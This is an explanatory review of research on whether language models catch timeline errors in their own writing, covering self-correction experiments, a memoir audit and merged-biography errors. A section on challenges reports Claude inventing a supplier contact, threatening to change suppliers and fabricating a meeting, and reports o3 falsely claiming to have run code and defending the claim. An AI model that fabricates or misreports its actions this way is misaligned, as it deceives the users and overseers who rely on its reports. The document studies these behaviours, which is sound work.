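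## Whether models notice impossible timelines in their own output

If a language model wrote Margaret Ellery's biography, it would have four chances to notice that somebody born in 1921 couldn't be 71 in 1986:

- while writing, when the age has just appeared and the model can still correct it
- later in the same conversation, if the user asks for a check
- in a new conversation, if somebody pastes in the finished text
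- when a user points out that the year and the age don't fit

"Notice" here means only that the model's output corrects or mentions the problem. Researchers have studied all four situations, but mostly with mistakes in arithmetic, logic, code and general knowledge rather than in dates.

### False claims in defence of a wrong answer

The best-known early experiment is in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (2023), in which Muru Zhang and colleagues asked ChatGPT and GPT-4 three sets of 500 yes-or-no questions. All the questions in a set had the same right answer.

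| Question | Right answer | A false claim that supported the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Is this number prime? | Always yes | 9,677 is 13 × 745 (which is really 9,685) |
| Did any US senator represent this state and attend this college? | Always no | John P. Hale attended the University of Pennsylvania |
| Can you get from one city to another on these 12 flights? | Always no | A flight that isn't on the list |

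Both models began their answers with yes or no at least 95% of the time, before giving any reasoning. GPT-4 got 17% of the questions right and ChatGPT got 40%. Every wrong answer came with a justification. The researchers took the false claim from each justification and asked the same model about it in a new conversation. GPT-4 rejected 87% of its own false claims and ChatGPT rejected 67%. For example, in the new conversation, GPT-4 said that Hale had gone to Bowdoin College.

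These rates depend partly on how the questions were designed. A model that tends to say no will wrongly deny that 9,677 is prime, and will then seem to recognise its mistake when it says that 9,677 isn't divisible by 13. The questions about senators and flights are better evidence, because the model had to switch from yes to no.

Asking the models to think step by step before answering eliminated the errors about senators and greatly reduced the others. About 95% of the answers GPT-4 still got wrong included a false claim that it could reject when asked about it separately.

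Zhang and colleagues call this snowballing. They suggest that once "No" is in the text, whatever follows has to support it to be coherent. *Why and How LLMs Hallucinate* (2025) gives a similar explanation, in which a false statement in the text strengthens the model's association with further false ones.

Snowballing could make contradictions rarer in a life story. If a model starts with a false birth year and fits every later date to it, it will write more false dates, but the timeline will be consistent. The researchers could expose the false claims in their experiment because those claims conflicted with arithmetic, a list of flights or a real senator's record, but an invented graduation year for an invented person may not conflict with anything.

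### Noticing an error while writing

*Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) compares how models treat the same error in two places. In one version, the user's message contains a question and a wrong answer, such as 1 + 1 = 3. In the other, the model's own reply begins with the wrong answer, as if the model had written it, and the model continues from there. A model that corrects the error only in the first version has the knowledge it needs but doesn't use it in the second.

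The table shows how often models without a long reasoning stage went on to reach the right answer. The last column covers replies in which Tsui added "Wait" after the error.

| Error | In the user's message | In the model's reply | In the model's reply, plus "Wait" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers to trivial questions | 91% | 50% | 96% |
| Errors planted in worked maths problems | 88% | 18% | 80% |
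| Errors that models had made in harder maths problems | 62% | 20% | 50% |

Tsui calls the gap between the first two columns a blind spot and measures it as

blind spot = 1 − (share corrected in the model's reply / share corrected in the user's message)

For the planted maths errors, the blind spot is 1 − 0.183/0.881, or about 79%. The average for 14 models was 64.5%. Claude Sonnet 4, which Tsui tested separately, had a blind spot of 41%.

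"Wait" closed most of the gap. But every reply in the test contained an error, so these figures don't show how often the word would make a model abandon a right answer.

One test resembles a timeline because the model has to follow a series of swaps to work out who ends up with which object. The blind spot averaged 78% on these problems for four models, compared with 48% on logic puzzles. Qwen3 14B solved almost every swapping problem when the error was in the user's message, but only 10% of them when the error was in its own reply.

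Reasoning models had a small blind spot or none at all, but DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B still missed about a third of the errors in the harder maths problems. It corrected 66% when the errors were in its own reply and 63% when they were in the user's message.

Reasoning models have more trouble with long mistakes. In *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) inserted bad reasoning into the thinking that open models do before they answer. Some passages addressed a different question, and others addressed the right question but got it wrong. When asked, the larger models were nearly perfect at recognising off-topic passages, but accuracy dropped sharply when the same passages were in their own thinking. The researchers read 30 failures caused by short off-topic passages and found that the model had continued with the wrong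 topic in 28 of them.

An instruction to look for mistakes had almost no effect. Adding "But wait, let me think again" helped more, especially after wrong solutions, but accuracy on those questions reached at most about half its normal level.

These results are compatible with Tsui's if a model can correct one wrong number more easily than a whole line of argument. Ellery's age at retirement is one wrong number, but a false year of birth may be harder to correct when five later dates depend on it.

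The few examples that involve dates are mixed. GPT-4.1 corrected itself mid-answer about Hayes and Eisenhower, but Claude 3.5 contradicted its own dates for *Ben 10*, and the Qwen3 models in Li and colleagues' study wrote errors despite being less certain at those points.

### Reviewing the text afterwards

Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) found in *Self-Attribution Bias* that it matters whether a user asks for a review in the same conversation or a new one. In one experiment, models wrote code to fix software problems and rated its correctness in the same reply, in a later turn, or in a new conversation where the code appeared in the user's message. Running the code against a set of tests showed which fixes worked.

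In a new conversation, the model's ratings separated working from failing code almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.99. The AUROC fell to 0.92 when the model gave its ratings in a later turn and 0.89 when it gave them in the same reply. At 0.89, the model would rank a failing fix above a working one about 11% of the time, compared with 1% in a new conversation. Ratings rose most for failing code, where inflated ratings do the most harm.

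All ten models in the study, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, showed the bias in at least some tests. Telling a model in a new conversation that it had written the code made little difference, so the bias comes mainly from the text's position in the conversation. Giving Claude Sonnet 4 more room to reason didn't reliably reduce the bias in a related test on security risks. The reasoning models Tsui tested did much better, but they were continuing a maths solution, whereas the models in this study were rating finished work.

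To check a biography, it is better to paste it into a new conversation than to ask "Are you sure about the dates?" in the old one. It is less clear how much this helps with ordinary errors. Tsui also collected mistakes that three small models had actually made and left uncorrected, and put them in the user's message. The models corrected only 4% to 11% of them.

That is far below the 87% of false claims that GPT-4 rejected in the snowballing study. GPT-4 was a much stronger model, and its task was easier because Zhang and colleagues picked out one false claim and asked a yes-or-no question about it. The small models in Tsui's test received a whole answer and had to find the error themselves, as a model checking a biography would.

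Stronger models may not be better at reviewing their own output. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (Lee, 2026) cites a 2026 study which found that weaker models correct a larger share of their own errors than stronger ones do. The suggested reason is that a strong model has few easy mistakes left to find.

### When a user points out the problem

A user who quotes two conflicting dates has already found the contradiction, so the model only has to respond to it. But a plausible response isn't necessarily a good sign.

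Lee asked six models to match three handwritten exam answers to their writers, who were 17, 28 and 45. In 603 sessions, Lee then revealed the true ages and asked the model to explain its original guesses. DeepSeek V4 gave some perceptive-sounding explanations, mentioning stereotypes in 68 of 114. When the models had no information about where the answers came from, it had the lowest accuracy of the six, at 23% (random guessing would have scored 33%), and the highest average confidence, at 88%. Each session was separate, so the model couldn't learn from its earlier explanations, but the result shows that a good explanation of one mistake is weak evidence of good judgement in general.

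The model can also apologise and change one of the dates. That removes the contradiction but not the fabrication, and the user may trust the biography more than before.

The best-documented challenges concern models that invented a past for themselves. Anthropic's June 2025 report *Project Vend* describes how Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month. The model's instructions called it a digital agent and explained that people at Andon Labs, an AI safety company, could do physical work for it.

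On 31 March 2025, the model referred to a conversation about restocking with someone called Sarah at Andon Labs, but no such person existed. When an employee pointed this out, the model threatened to find another supplier. It also claimed to have signed the original contract in person at 742 Evergreen Terrace, the cartoon family's address in *The Simpsons*. According to the news site Futurism, an Andon Labs cofounder had told the model that it seemed to have hallucinated a phone call and that the company had no main office, but the model insisted that it had been there.

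The next morning the model promised to deliver products in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. When employees objected that a language model can't wear clothes, it tried to send many emails to Anthropic's security staff. Its notes then recorded a meeting, which also never happened, where security staff told it that somebody had modified it to believe it was human as an April Fool's joke. After giving employees this explanation, the model stopped claiming to be a person.

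The model resolved one contradiction by inventing another event that fit the date. Adding an identical twin made Klein and Warfield's detective story more coherent in the same way. Someone who read only the final explanation would find no conflict in its timing, but might doubt that a language model had attended a meeting.

In April 2025, the research organisation Transluce reported similar behaviour in a pre-release version of OpenAI's reasoning model o3. The model claimed to have run code on a 2021 MacBook Pro outside ChatGPT and copied the results into its answer, which it could not do. When users questioned such claims, it often defended them with elaborate justifications. One o3 user reported that the model claimed to have spent a weekend reading documents it had processed in 36 seconds, a contradiction that a timeline check could catch.

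These individual cases from older models don't show how often models respond this way. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) later described an early method for training a model to report when it has broken instructions or taken an unintended shortcut. A model that admitted it had never run the code would give the user more useful information than one that corrected the results.

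### Why models miss their own errors

There is good experimental evidence that models miss their own errors partly because they are committed to text they have already written. When Tsui moved an error from the user's message to the model's own reply and changed nothing else, correction rates fell sharply. Tsui also found that a model's internal activity differed consistently between processing an error in its own reply and processing the same error in a user's message. Shifting the activity of Llama 3.1 8B towards the pattern for user messages raised its correction rate on planted maths errors from 2% to 31%, while a random shift of the same size raised it only to 3%. The model corrected 65% of errors that really were in the user's message, so the shift reproduced only part of the effect.

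Training also affects the blind spot. Tsui counted words that often introduce a correction, such as "Wait" and "However", in public collections of training examples. In five ordinary collections, at least three quarters of the examples contained none. In two large collections written by reasoning models, the median example contained 30 such words in one and 170 in the other. Tsui then trained Llama 3.1 8B on 5,306 examples from one of these two, and its blind spot shrank by 76%. Although the main tests were mathematical, more than 98% of the training examples had nothing to do with mathematics, so the model seems to have learned a general habit of correcting errors.

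The experiment shows that models correct themselves more after seeing examples of corrections, but not that training rewards fluent answers. Tsui suggests that such examples are rare because people prefer polished answers, but didn't test this explanation.

A third possibility is that the model never rebuilds the timeline as it writes. *ConDABench* (2025), a benchmark for data analysis, correctly notes that nothing in a transformer, the standard design for language models, ensures that events in a text stay in chronological order, but this is not experimental evidence. The closest evidence comes from studies of other tasks. GPT-5 sorted presidents perfectly when it had enough room to reason, and structured notes reduced timeline and plot errors in Wan and Chen's stories. Neither study tested whether rebuilding a timeline helps a model notice a contradiction it has already written.

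The mechanism is still uncertain even for the well-supported causes. "Wait" barely shifts a model's activity towards the pattern for user messages, so it must work mostly in some other way. *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026) notes that earlier methods for improving self-correction don't explain formally why generating a token makes its error harder to detect.

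Invented pasts may have different causes. Models learn from text by people, who do visit offices and spend weekends reading, so these claims are natural continuations. Training may also have rewarded false claims of work when they convinced the grader. That could explain why o3 claimed to have run code, but a claim to have spent a weekend reading is too obviously false to convince a grader. For the shopkeeping episode, Anthropic says it doesn't know what triggered the confusion or how the model recovered.

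### Testing models on their own dates

None of these experiments measured how often a model notices an impossible date or age in a biography it has written. The snowballing study asked about senators' colleges but not their dates, and the ages in Lee's study belonged to the people who wrote the exam answers. *Existing LLMs Are Not Self-Consistent For Simple Tasks* (2025) found that models can give different dates for the same event, and that they answer "before" more often than "after". It did not test whether a model notices such conflicts when it reviews its own text.

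Conclusions about timelines therefore rest almost entirely on evidence about other kinds of error. They are more plausible for one-step mistakes like Ellery's age, which resemble Tsui's trivial questions, than for conflicts among several claims, like those in Colin Ashby's story.

Tsui's design could be adapted to measure this directly. Researchers would ask a model for short factual biographies of obscure people, some of whom don't exist. People would extract the dates by hand, and a solver would confirm that each timeline is possible. The researchers would then change one number in half of the biographies to create a contradiction, and test every biography in all four situations:

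| Situation | What the model receives | What counts as a success |
|---|---|---|
| While writing | Its own reply, cut off just after the changed number | It corrects the conflict as it continues |
| Review in the same conversation | Its full reply and a request to check for errors | It identifies the conflicting claims |
| Review in a new conversation | The same text and request, both in the user's message | It identifies the conflicting claims |
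| Challenge by a user | Its full reply and a message quoting the conflicting claims | It admits that it has no basis for the details, instead of just changing one |

The unaltered biographies would show how often a model reports contradictions that aren't there. Users would also have to challenge some consistent dates, because otherwise a model that apologised every time would score very well. For each planted contradiction, the researchers would separately ask a question such as how old someone born in 1921 could be in 1986. A model that answers correctly but misses the error in the biography can do the calculation but did not notice that it was needed.

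About 100 altered biographies per situation would usually be enough to distinguish a 40% success rate from a 60% one, but distinguishing 50% from 60% would require nearly 400. Testing whether models notice while writing would mostly be limited to open models, because many companies don't let users insert text into a model's reply.

Planted contradictions may also be easier to notice than accidental ones, so the researchers would need some of both. Finding 300 accidental ones would take between 4,000 and 45,000 biographies of 500 words, at the error rates estimated earlier from stories. A program could do the first search, but people would still have to read a sample of the biographies in which it found none, since it may miss the same contradictions that models do.

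## Generated life stories and articles compared with the record

Internal checks can only find errors that contradict something else in the text or another answer. To see how many errors these checks miss, researchers have to compare generated text with records of what happened.

### A year of invented memories

Heather Wilde Renze, an early employee of the note-taking company Evernote, had unusually good material for comparing generated life stories with the record. In July and August 2025 she used ChatGPT to draft a gift book with one first-person entry for each day of a leap year. The 366 entries average 543 words, and each is a story about her life. The OpenAI models received a template, two sample entries with some personal facts, and a quotation for the day, but not her two memoirs or her other writing.

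In July 2026, before publishing the book, she had agents based on Claude check the central scene of every entry against those memoirs, her articles and talks, and other records. Renze (2026), in *Auditing the Synthetic Memoir*, reports the verdicts:

| Verdict | What it means | Entries |
|---|---|---|
| Verified | The record confirms the scene | 12 (3.3%) |
| Weak | The people or places are real, but the scene is invented | 227 (62.0%) |
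| Unverified | Nothing in the record resembles the scene | 108 (29.5%) |
| Contradicted | The record shows that a claim is false | 19 (5.2%) |

Most of the 12 verified entries cover well-known facts of her career, such as joining Evernote as employee number eight, or stories she has told in public for years. Unsurprisingly, the models invented most of the rest, since the template asked for memories they had no access to. The invented scenes count as fabrications because the book was going to present them as her life.

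The audit covers only one person, who is also the paper's author. A model assigned the labels, and Renze personally ruled on only four points. An earlier version of the paper wrongly described the labels as human work, and an outside review caught the mistake. "Unverified" doesn't mean false, because most days in anyone's life leave no record.

Two more models, from a different family, each re-rated a sample of 60 entries. The first agreed with the original audit on whether an entry was verified in 57 of 60 cases, but the original audit had verified only three of those entries, so a rater that verified nothing would have agreed just as often. The second model verified nothing in its own sample and agreed in 59 of 60 cases. The new ratings support the conclusion that very few scenes check out, but they are weak evidence about which ones do.

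Agreement on the four categories was only fair to moderate. The first rater chose the same category 63% of the time, when chance alone would have produced 40%. Cohen's kappa, a measure that is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, is then

κ = (0.633 − 0.402) / (1 − 0.402) ≈ 0.39

The second rater's kappa was 0.57. Many disagreements were about what counts as a real setting. In one entry, Renze works 80-hour weeks at Evernote. She did work there, but no document mentions the hours, so the original auditor called the entry unverified and both new raters called it weak.

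The number of contradicted entries is uncertain too. In the first rater's sample, the original audit had marked two entries as contradicted. The new rater marked six, and the two lists had one entry in common. At the new rater's rate, the whole book would contain about 37 contradicted entries instead of 19.

### Newer models and her own documents

In August 2026, Renze used the original prompt to have two newer models write entries for 60 of the days. She also gave GPT-5.4 excerpts from her documents and told it to write a second set using only material the excerpts supported. Other models then rated these entries and the 2025 ones, with no labels showing which was which.

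| Who wrote the 60 entries | Verified | Weak | Unverified |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 2025 OpenAI models | 1 | 16 | 43 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0 | 1 | 59 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0 | 14 | 46 |
| GPT-5.4 with her documents | 10 | 26 | 24 |

Without the documents, neither newer model produced a scene that the raters could confirm, and 50 of the 60 entries (83.3%) still failed when the models had the documents.

That 83.3% probably overstates how much GPT-5.4 invented. A program chose the excerpts by searching her documents for up to six words from the day's quotation, so on many days it may have found no suitable story. The raters also had instructions to mark an entry as unverified if it made no claim they could check. If the model had no suitable story and reflected on the quotation instead of inventing a memory, they would still have marked its entry as unverified.

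The raters saw only short excerpts from the record and marked no entry as contradicted, not even the 2025 ones. The reruns therefore can't show whether newer models contradict the record less often.

### Could dates have exposed the false entries?

Renze lists the 19 contradicted entries with a short summary of each, but withholds the full text to protect her privacy. She doesn't consider whether a timeline check could have caught them. The classification below is new to this report and uses only the summaries, so it could miss contradictions in the full entries.

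| Could a timeline check catch it? | Date of entry | What the entry describes |
|---|---|---|
| Yes, from the entry alone | None | |
| Possibly, by comparing entries | 4, 14 and 19 April | A car accident in adulthood |
| | 15 April | Her first keynote speech, in Antarctica |
| | 10 August | A surprise party for her 50th birthday |
| No | 8 and 29 August | An RV trip with her children |
| | 3, 11 and 23 December | Sailing across oceans, or preparing to |
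| | 26 March, 2 September, 2 December | Details of an illness |
| | 7 February, 24 August, 2 October | Scenes involving AntarctiConf, a technical conference |
| | 4 May | Never trying to learn Spanish |
| | 2 August | A sailboat as a reward |
| | 17 August | Advice about standards, with a quotation from a colleague |

The accident is the best candidate for comparison. A verified entry for 30 May describes a near-fatal car accident in Renze's teens, while the three April entries refer to an accident in adulthood that never happened. A person could have two accidents, so a checker would have to assume that all four entries refer to the same one. The entry for 14 April supports that assumption because it mentions "the car accident", as if there had been only one. The entry for 19 April says she spent a decade trying to be liked before a car hit her. If that was the accident in her teens, she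 would have had to start between the ages of three and nine.

The 50th birthday is the only claim in the list that subtraction can disprove. Peliplat's *Heather Wilde*, an online biography, gives her date of birth as 20 November 1976, so she turned 50 in November 2026, more than a year after a model described the party. To catch this, a checker needs her date of birth and the date of writing, and the summary gives neither. Another entry might give her year of birth, but without the date of writing, a reader who opened the book in 2027 would see nothing impossible about a 50-year-old remembering her party.

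The keynote speech is a weaker candidate, because checking the two other entries about her first keynote would help only if they listed a different place or an incompatible date.

The other 14 entries contain false claims that fit any timeline. Renze has no children, but a trip with children could have happened in any year. She did live in an RV at Disney World, so the invented children appear in a partly true setting. In the 7 February entry, she is too scared to apply to AntarctiConf, then applies and gets in. Her GitHub profile lists her as a co-founder of the conference. Anyone who knew that would doubt the story at once, but checking its dates would reveal nothing wrong.

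The sailboat entry is closer to a chronological error. In her account on the careers site Roadtrip Nation, she worked remotely from a sailboat in Mexico during Evernote's early stages, so the boat can't have been a reward for the company's later success. It could still have been a reward for an earlier job, so a checker would need to know which job the entry refers to.

Comparing entries can also make false claims seem more credible. Several falsehoods recur months apart in the book, with up to five entries referring to children and up to four to ocean sailing. These entries agree with each other, much as a model asked the same question repeatedly may give the same wrong answer each time. The repetition may simply have arisen because Renze worked with the models over several days, and one entry could have influenced later ones.

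A timeline check could therefore have caught at most five of the 19, and apparently none without a second entry or an outside fact. These numbers don't estimate the check's recall for the whole book, because the auditor compared each scene with the record and didn't look for conflicts between entries. The 335 weak and unverified entries may contain uncounted contradictions.

### Real events in a false order

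A news article can mislead readers even when every event in it is real, if it puts the events in the wrong order. Wang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Evidence Coherence Trap*, give an example from the first impeachment of Donald Trump. One false story said that Congressman Adam Schiff gave his version of Trump's call with the Ukrainian president before the White House released its memorandum of the call. In fact, the memorandum came out the day before Schiff spoke. Both orders are possible, so a reader needs the actual dates to know which is right.

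Wang and colleagues built a test called ChronoFake from 30,706 generated articles about real events. They extracted dated events from Wikipedia, grouped those involving the same people or organisations, and produced three kinds of article:

- 10,390 true articles that tell the events in order
- 10,391 true articles with flashbacks, which start with a later event but make the real order clear
- 9,925 false articles that rearrange the events so that the order they imply is wrong

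The flashbacks are a useful control. Without them, a detector could score well by treating every article that jumps back in time as false.

About 68% of the articles are true, so a program that always answers "true" gets about 68% right. Wang and colleagues trained a range of detectors on part of ChronoFake and tested them on articles drawn from other Wikipedia pages. They also trained four of the detectors on two ordinary fake-news collections and tested them on ChronoFake.

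| Detector | What it uses | Accuracy, trained on ChronoFake | Accuracy, trained on other news |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | The article | 79.7% | not tested |
| SheepDog | The article | 81.6% | 64.3% |
| DRES | The article | 81.9% | 66.4% |
| MUSER | The article and retrieved evidence | 76.5% | 55.4% |
| DelSA | The article and retrieved evidence | 89.2% | 69.7% |

DelSA, the researchers' own system, first uses a language model to list the events in an article and work out the order that the article implies, including from phrases such as "two years earlier". It then searches Wikipedia for sentences about each event and tries to choose ones from the right period, since a company may have had several mergers or a politician several elections. It uses the dates in those sentences to put the events in order. A trained classifier then compares the two orders and predicts whether the article is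 false.

Retrieved evidence wasn't enough by itself: MUSER, which uses it, did worse than the best detectors that read only the article. Wang and colleagues explain that systems using retrieved evidence tend to check each event separately. Every event in a ChronoFake article passes that check, whatever order the article puts them in.

The 82% for DRES seems to show that text alone reveals many false timelines. Some of the articles can be caught that way. In one, a post office in Ebor closes, reopens and then opens for the first time. The office opened in 1868, closed in 1869 and reopened in 1910, but a reader can spot the error without these dates because an office can't close before it has opened. Other false articles must resemble the Schiff story, where either order makes sense. Wang and colleagues don't report how many articles are of each kind.

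Trained detectors might also be using traces of how the articles were made, since each of the three kinds came from a different procedure. Without working out a timeline, a detector could learn to associate the flashback articles' explicit phrases about looking back with truth, and any awkward transitions left by rearranging events with falsehood. Drawing the test articles from different Wikipedia pages stops a detector from relying on remembered facts, but it doesn't remove these traces, because the test articles were made by the same procedures as the training articles.

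Detectors have learned similar shortcuts elsewhere. *Truth over Tricks* (2025) found that true and false items in existing misinformation collections differed in sentiment, style, topic and how predictable the wording was. Detectors trained on these collections learned to rely on such differences, which don't make a statement true or false.

The last column of the table fits this explanation. Without training on ChronoFake, DRES did slightly worse than always answering "true". But this could also be because the other two collections weren't designed around false timelines, so training on them would do little to teach a detector that order matters. Even DelSA, which calculates both orders, beat the 68% by only about two points. A better test would swap two events in a true article, leave the rest of the wording alone and see whether the detector's answer changes. Testing a leading reasoning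 model with no special training would also help, because it wouldn't have learned ChronoFake's traces.

### One biography, two people

A model can also produce a false life story by combining true facts about people who share a name. Chiang and Lee (2024), in *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies*, asked models to write biographies for 500 names, each shared by several people on Wikipedia. The models received five Wikipedia passages, often about more than one of these people.

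Llama 2 13B wrote a biography of Dick Hanley that said he was born in 1936 and died in 1970. The swimmer Dick Hanley was born in 1936, but a different Dick Hanley, known for American football, died in 1970. FActScore, a common measure of accuracy, splits a text into single facts and checks each one separately. It gave this biography 100% because Wikipedia supports every fact for one Hanley or the other.

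Chiang and Lee therefore developed a stricter score. If a paragraph appears to describe one person, every fact in it has to be true of the same person. Human annotators applied both scores to 100 biographies from each of three models, all now old:

| Model | Facts true of anyone with the name | Facts true of the same person |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 98.3% | 92.1% |
| Tulu 2 13B | 91.9% | 83.2% |
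| Llama 2 13B | 94.8% | 78.4% |

ChatGPT usually made clear that it was describing several people. Llama 2 13B almost always wrote what looked like a single biography, although the facts came from an average of 1.7 people.

A timeline check passes the merged Hanley, because dying at 33 or 34 is sad but ordinary. Suppose a merged biography takes its year of birth *b* from one person and its year of death *d* from another. It gets past the most basic checks if

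0 ≤ *d* − *b* ≤ 122

where 122 is the longest verified lifespan. Every other dated event must also fall between *b* and *d*, and the person must be old enough for it. If the biography had included a coaching job from the 1920s, it would have put Hanley in work before he was born.

When a model merges two people into one, the difference between their lifetimes matters most for catching the error. *Constructing Disambiguated Knowledge Bases from Large Language Models at Scale* (2026) describes a program that wrongly treated two women called Eleonora Gonzaga as one. The later woman married the Holy Roman Emperor Ferdinand II in 1622, about a century after the earlier one lived. A biography that combined the earlier woman's birth date with the later woman's wedding date would have her marrying at well over 100.

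Google's AI search summaries made an even more obvious mistake in 2024. When somebody asked which presidents had attended the University of Wisconsin–Madison, the answer included Andrew Jackson, who died in 1845, and gave his graduation date as 2005. Fortune (2024) traced the error to a university page about alumni who shared names with presidents. The error was easy to spot because Jackson's dates, like those of Nietzsche and Watt, are general knowledge.

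Dates help much less when the two people being confused lived at the same time. PPC Land's *Google AI incorrectly declares journalist Dave Barry dead* reports that in July 2025, Google's summary correctly included the columnist's Pulitzer Prize but gave 20 November 2024 as the date of his death. The summary had mixed his details with those of a political activist of the same name who died in 2016. A death in 2024 is consistent with the columnist's career, and the best evidence against it was that he was still alive and had complained about the error.

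Some mergers of two people's lives involve no dates. The Canadian fiddler Ashley MacIsaac is suing Google over an AI summary that, according to the lawsuit, falsely stated that he had committed serious sexual offences. CKOM, a Canadian radio station, reports that MacIsaac told reporters the claims came from articles about another man in Atlantic Canada with the same last name. Two men living in the same region at the same time can have compatible timelines.

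### A judge with a list of known errors

Martin Monperrus chose a biography that should be free of this problem, the researcher's own, because nobody else is known to have the same name. Monperrus read the models' accounts and marked every false statement by hand.

The dates the models got wrong were close to the real ones. Monperrus was born in 1981 and received a doctorate in 2008. GPT-4 got both years wrong, giving 1978 and 2009, but its timeline is plausible because 30 or 31 is a normal age to finish a doctorate. Other models dated the doctorate to 2007, which is just as plausible.

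Monperrus also tested whether models could mark the biographies. The judges worked from a list of all the false statements Monperrus had already found across the models' answers, not from a true biography. They had to identify which of these statements appeared in a particular biography.

| Judge | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.99 | 0.88 | 0.93 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.72 | 0.92 | 0.81 |
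| GPT-5.2 | 0.65 | 0.88 | 0.74 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.59 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.25 | 0.34 | 0.29 |

The best judge was almost never wrong when it flagged an error, and it found seven of every eight known errors. The judges only have to recognise a listed error in different words, which is easier than checking a biography against a full record, but they can't find errors that aren't on the list. If the next model wrongly gave 1979 as the year of birth, a judge could report it only if the list already included 1979.

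The list helped prevent errors. When Gemini 3 Pro wrote its own biography of Monperrus without the list, it made four, including dating the doctorate to 2007.
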